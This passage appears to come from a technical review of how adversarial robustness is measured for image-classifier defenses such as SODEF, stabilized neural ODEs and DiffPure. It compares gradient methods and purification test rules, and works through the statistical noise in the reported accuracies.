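*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Qiyu Kang, 2021) proposed SODEF, which puts a differential equation between a classifier's feature layers and its final layers. Training shapes the equation so that an image's features lie near a stable point. The features of a slightly altered image should settle at the same point and get the same label.

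The version that other groups tested starts from an adversarially trained classifier. Adding the equation appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim backpropagated through the solver's steps instead and got 49.28%, so the defense had made the classifier about four points less robust.

Croce and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without differentiating the equation. They attacked the plain classifier and ran the resulting images through SODEF, which classified 52.2% of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 53.9% for the classifier alone. The designers had also tried a transfer attack, but they used AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image when it fails. Because the plain classifier was already robust, most of the images they transferred were clean. With that setting, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9%,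 nearly nine points higher than in their own transfer attack.

An evaluator's choice of solver can also mask a gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed a differential equation whose solutions provably stay close together when their starting points are close. They replaced the first layer of an ordinary classifier with it and trained the classifier without attacked images. This model seemed more robust than adversarially trained networks. They then trained versions of it with different solvers and attacked each with PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

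| Solver | 20 attack rounds | 1,000 attack rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 0% | 0% |
| Dopri5, adaptive steps, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Dopri5, adaptive steps, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% | 46.20% |

An adaptive solver makes two estimates of each step and takes a smaller step if they differ by more than the tolerance. The step sizes therefore depend on the image. Huang and colleagues conclude that this dependence disturbs the gradient that PGD follows, and that the robustness comes from the solver rather than the stable equation. The disturbance did not stop the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, or the gradient-free SPSA attack.

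The solver clearly plays a part in masking the gradient, but how it does so is less certain. It always integrates to the same end time, so the step sizes can affect the output only through numerical error. If numerical error explained all the masking, a tight tolerance should remove most of it, yet accuracy was still 46.20% after 1,000 rounds at a tolerance of 0.001. With another adaptive solver, Bosh3, tightening the tolerance had no consistent effect. Each row of the table also describes a separately trained network, so some of the difference may come from the networks. A finite-difference check on one of the Dopri5 networks would show whether PGD's gradient was wrong or was correct but unhelpful.

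### Classifiers that repeat their own layers

A deep equilibrium model repeats one layer until its output stops changing. If the repetitions end before then, implicit differentiation can give a gradient with the wrong signs.

Suppose such a layer works on two pixels, starts from zero and would eventually reproduce the input image. Each repetition halves the remaining error in the pixels' average but reduces the error in their difference by only 1%. Let the classifier's gradient at the output be (−0.2, 0.8). Implicit differentiation treats the output as equal to the input, so it returns the same gradient. After ten repetitions, the average has almost settled, but the difference has covered less than a tenth of the distance to its final value. The exact gradient is then (0.25, 0.35), so the attacker should brighten the first pixel, whereas the implicit gradient would lead them to darken it.

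An evaluator can detect this by running the layer longer and checking whether the output changes. If it does, checkpointing the iterations gives the exact gradient of the deployed model.

Classifiers with recurrent feedback pass an image through their layers several times, using the results from later layers to adjust earlier ones. With a fixed number of passes, they are ordinary chains of steps, so their gradients need no implicit derivative. Their states are layer activations, which take more memory than images. But the designer usually has to backpropagate through the same passes on whole batches of images to train the network, so lack of memory would be a poor reason to attack a single image with an approximate gradient.

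## How much of the drop comes from the gradient and how much from the test?

When a purifier uses random noise, the classifier often labels the same attacked image correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Wang and colleagues purified attacked CIFAR-10 images ten times each with DiffPure, and 46.3% of the images received both correct and incorrect labels.

Besides the type of gradient, robust accuracy therefore depends on how many noise draws the attacker averages in each round, how many purifications the evaluator judges, and the rule for judging them. Kassis and colleagues alone report exact-gradient results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 that range from 17% to 48%, and most of that spread comes from the judging rule.

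### Noise draws in the attack

To see how many draws a gradient needs, Kassis and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 image and computed its gradient through DiffPure 20 times for each number of draws. They found the distance from each of the 20 gradients to the one farthest from it and averaged those distances. The average fell steeply at first and levelled off at around 64 draws, while most earlier attacks used 10 to 20.

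The error of any average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of draws. Going from 10 draws to 64 therefore cuts the error by a factor of 2.5, and doubling to 128 cuts it by only a further factor of 1.4. There is no special threshold at 64, and a single image can't show how much the number varies between images.

A steadier gradient also doesn't necessarily break more images. In *ADBM*, doubling the draws from 20 to 40 made no noticeable difference to DiffPure's robust accuracy. DiffHammer normally uses ten draws. When Wang and colleagues used five, DiffPure's worst-case robustness was 2.3 points higher, and with twenty it was 1.8 points lower. The effect is probably small because PGD draws fresh noise in every round, so errors in one round's signs partly cancel over the next hundred. An attack with only a few rounds has less chance to recover from a noisy gradient, which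 may be why 128 draws worked well in Kassis and colleagues' ten-round attack.

### One purification, the worst of ten, or a vote

Let p be the chance that the classifier mislabels one purification of a given attacked image. In a single-purification test, the evaluator purifies the finished image once, and the defense passes with probability 1 − p. In a worst-case test with N purifications, the defense passes only if every label is right, which has probability (1 − p)^N. In a majority-vote test, the attacker normally has to fool the classifier on more than half of the purified copies. The table gives the chance that the defense passes each test, with ten copies in the last two columns.

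| Chance of a wrong label per purification | Single purification | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

An image with a 20% failure rate will almost always pass the vote and fail the worst-case test, so the same attack can look weak or very effective depending on the rule.

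The single-purification test matches DiffPure's intended use, which is to purify once and then classify, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the defense is right on the first try. But it is noisy, because one draw isn't enough to distinguish an image that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 60% of the time. Purifying each image ten times and averaging the share of correct labels estimates the same quantity with less noise. Wang and colleagues report this as average robustness. One image out of 256 can lower the average by at most 1/256, which contradicts Kassis and colleagues' objection that a few fragile images can dominate it.

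The argument for the worst-case test is that attackers can try again. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone trying to log in, who can resubmit the same image and needs to fool the system only once. They prove that an evaluator who purifies each image fewer times than the attacker can submit it cannot estimate the attacker's chances without bias, and that the natural estimate is too favourable to the defense. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p = 10% and the attacker has ten tries. The defense survives all ten with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. An evaluator who purifies each such image once sees 90% of them pass and, with no other information, has to count those as safe. For DiffPure, Wang and colleagues estimate that testing with one purification overstated robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points.

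Using ten copies is a choice, however. A login system may block someone after ten failures, but Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam or phishing filter often keeps no record of who submitted what, so the attacker can retry without limit. They add that any randomized defense eventually fails given enough queries. Yet in their own tests, DiffPure's worst-case robustness was about the same with ten copies (17.19%) as with 128 (17.58%), although the 128-copy attack also averaged more draws per gradient. The images that survived seem to be ones that DiffPure hardly ever misclassifies.

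Majority voting changes the defense as well as the test, and Kassis and colleagues propose it as a replacement for purifying once. Purifying ten copies of a CIFAR-10 image together takes little longer than purifying one, and voting improved clean accuracy from 89.06% to 91.02%. But the vote is still random. If p is 40%, a vote of ten is wrong 17% of the time, and an attacker with ten submissions has an 84% chance of at least one success. With 128 voters, a single vote is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the attacker's chance over ten submissions falls to about 8%.

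Voting also helps only against some attacks. Another attack by Kassis and colleagues makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits their visibility rather than their size. It left DiffPure with about 3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with a vote of 128. That result uses a different perturbation limit, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of gradients or tests at 8/255.

### Splitting the drop

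Kassis and colleagues ran BPDA and the exact gradient under both the majority-vote and worst-case tests, which lets us separate the effect of the gradient from that of the test. They used the WideResNet-70-16 classifier, 256 CIFAR-10 images and ten copies per test.

| Defense | Test | BPDA | Exact gradient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Majority vote | 72.27% | 39.45% | 32.8 |
| DiffPure | Worst case | 32.81% | 17.19% | 15.6 |
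| GDMP | Majority vote | 53.52% | 16.80% | 36.7 |
| GDMP | Worst case | 27.73% | 7.03% | 20.7 |

Under majority vote, replacing BPDA with the exact gradient lowers DiffPure's robust accuracy by about 33 points. Switching to the worst-case test while keeping the exact gradient lowers it by another 22 points. The gradient accounts for 60% of the total 55-point drop.

Making the changes in the opposite order gives a different split. Switching BPDA to the worst-case test lowers DiffPure's robust accuracy by 39 points, and the exact gradient then lowers it by only 16 more, or 28% of the total drop. The two splits differ because either change alone is enough to break some images. Compared with BPDA and a vote, the exact gradient alone breaks 84 more of the 256 images, the worst-case test alone breaks 101 more, and both together break 141 more. If every image broken by one change stays broken when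 both are made, then at least 44 images can be broken by either change alone.

For GDMP, the gradient accounts for 37 of the 46 points if it is changed before the test and 21 if it is changed after. Once the attacker has the exact gradient, the choice of test matters less for GDMP than for DiffPure (10 points compared with 22). This is probably because most attacked images fail in nearly every purification, and an image can pass one test and fail the other only if its outcome varies between purifications.

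The majority-vote rows are the better measure of the gradient, because a weak attack can do well in a worst-case test by luck. Some worst-case failures happen without an attack. When Wang and colleagues purified clean images ten times with DiffPure, average accuracy was 90.98%, but only 76.56% of the images got the right label all ten times. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy with one purification even in their worst-case results, so the apparent fall from 89% to 17% includes mistakes that the defense makes on unattacked images.

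The worst-case test also gives the attacker many more than ten chances, because it checks ten fresh copies after every attack round and stops at the first mistake. An attack of 100 rounds can therefore involve 1,000 purifications, and a defense that mislabelled an image once in a thousand tries would fail 63% of runs that long. The test corresponds to an attacker who submits a slightly different image ten times after every round, which is much more persistent than submitting a finished image ten times.

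Wang and colleagues ran BPDA, a weak attack, for up to 150 rounds with ten copies per round and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. DiffPure's average robustness was 79.36%, about 12 points below its clean accuracy, but its worst-case robustness was 45.31%, 31 points below the clean worst-case figure. An evaluator could measure how much of the 31-point drop is due to chance by running the same test for the same number of rounds on the unchanged image.

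In one case, nearly all of the gap comes from the test. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier that had 60.0% robust accuracy without a purifier. Average robustness was 53.53% under BPDA and 53.30% under their PGD attack through the purifier, so the choice between those gradients made almost no difference, though the PGD attack relied on the faulty gradient code. Worst-case robustness was lower, at 35.15% and 36.32%, because the purifier made a deterministic classifier random, which gave the attacker extra tries.

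### A stricter test of the finished image

Yiming Liu and colleagues' test purifies the finished attack 20 times and fails the image if any purified copy gets a wrong label. This is stricter than purifying once but less strict than checking after every round. Kassis and colleagues report results from this test on the WideResNet-28-10, so each defense's old claim can be compared with its stricter result.

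| Defense | Approximate gradient, one purification | Exact gradient, one purification | Exact gradient, worst of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% (adjoint) | 48.05% | 30.86% |
| GDMP | 75.59% (BPDA) | 19.53% | 10.55% |

For DiffPure, the better gradient accounted for about 23 points of the drop and the stricter test for another 17. For GDMP, the gradient accounted for 56 points and the test for 9. This split is rough because the approximate results come from other groups, and Kassis and colleagues changed their attack settings between the last two columns (from 10 rounds with 128 draws to 20 rounds with 10 draws). It still supports the majority-vote comparison, since the gradient accounted for more of the drop than the test in both defenses.

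On the larger WideResNet-70-16, the 20-purification test gave 35.16% for DiffPure and 8.59% for GDMP. Kassis and colleagues report the same two figures elsewhere for a worst-case test with a single copy per round. Two experiments would be unlikely to match on both defenses, so one table may contain results from the other, and the single-copy figures are best left out of any comparison.

Kassis and colleagues didn't run BPDA on ImageNet, so their results there show the effect of the test but not of the gradient. With the exact gradient and eight copies, DiffPure's robust accuracy with a WideResNet-50-2 was 29.69% under majority vote and 12.11% in the worst case. With DeiT-S, it was 32.81% and 21.09%.

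### Why 17% and 42% can both be right

The two best-known exact-gradient results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 look incompatible. Kassis and colleagues report 17.19%, while Du and colleagues report 41.76%. Both used the same perturbation limit and up to 100 attack rounds.

The difference comes mainly from the test. The 17.19% is a worst-case result, whereas Du and colleagues average the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. They do this to approximate the defense as a fixed classifier that averages over infinitely many purifications. Averaging is close to voting, and Kassis and colleagues' majority-vote result of 39.45% is only 2.3 points lower than Du and colleagues' result.

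Averaging and voting can still give different labels. If three purified copies give the correct class leads of 1, 1 and −5 over its closest rival, the correct class wins the vote two to one, but its average lead is −1, so averaging returns the wrong label. The two groups also used different images, different numbers of copies and different classifiers (WideResNet-70-16 for Kassis and colleagues, the smaller WideResNet-28-10 for Du and colleagues). With 128 voters instead of ten, Kassis and colleagues got about 48%, which is farther from Du and colleagues' figure. The attack Kassis and colleagues used probably stops as soon as one majority vote goes wrong, and a larger vote is less likely to go wrong by chance.

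On ImageNet, the results are also close when the tests are similar. For the WideResNet-50-2, Du and colleagues measured 34% with 50 purifications, and Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% with a vote of eight.

### How much is chance?

For a robust accuracy of r measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is about √(r(1−r)/n).

| Result | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 17.19%, worst case | 256 | 2.4 points |
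| 39.45%, majority vote | 256 | 3.1 points |
| 41.76%, average of 50 | 510 | 2.2 points |

The 2.3-point gap between the vote and the average could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 3.7 points. The effects of the gradient and the test in DiffPure, between 16 and 39 points, are far too large to be chance. Kassis and colleagues published no error bars, saying that these would have required too much computation.

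The noise in the purifier can change the result even if two evaluations use the same images. Du and colleagues ran three attacks on the same 60 images and tested each set of attacked images with different numbers of purifications.

| Purifications per image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 5.36 |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 2.55 |
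| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 1.67 |

The number of correct images ranged from 29 to 35 with one purification and from 33 to 35 with 50. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and 5.36 is probably too high. If every image had a 50% chance of being classified correctly, the standard deviation for 60 images would be about 6.5 points, but many images have chances that aren't close to 50%, which lowers it.

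Using more images also reduces this noise. If the images vary independently, the standard deviation for 510 images would be about 1.8 points with one purification and about 0.6 with 50. So a single purification is accurate enough to detect a 20-point effect in a large test, but not to rank two attacks that differ by three points. But extra purifications can't correct for an unusual choice of images. Robust accuracy was higher on the 60 images than on all 510, by about 11 points with one purification and about 15 with 50.

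Using 50 copies was a compromise between running time and reliably separating the correct class's average score from the highest wrong one. In the tests behind this choice, more copies separated the two scores in a larger share of images.

### Counting the first success

An evaluator who checks the image after every attack round can also mistake a chance misclassification for a successful attack. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of purifications and the attack makes no progress. Over 100 rounds with one check each, the chance of at least one wrong label is 99.4%, so the evaluator would almost certainly count the attack as a success. If the saved image were purified again, the classifier would label it correctly 95% of the time.

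Du and colleagues warn against counting an attack as successful the first time the image fools the classifier. In one example they plot, the loss was much lower at that point than later in the attack, and it took about 20 rounds to settle. They therefore test either the final image or the one with the highest loss, using fresh noise, and find little difference between the two choices.

They applied the same check to the images from their own run of DiffAttack. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.57% with 50 purifications, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had published. The DDPM purifier's was 67.65%, compared with 54.69%.

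Counting early successes doesn't explain all of that 15-point gap for DiffPure. Kang and colleagues' small test set leaves a wide margin of error on the published figure, and their attack doesn't stop at the first success. Part of the gap comes from the number of purifications, because robust accuracy on Du and colleagues' images rose from 55.49% with one purification to 61.57% with 50. Averaging helps the defense only on images it usually gets right, so many of the images that fooled DiffPure once would have failed to fool it on most other tries.
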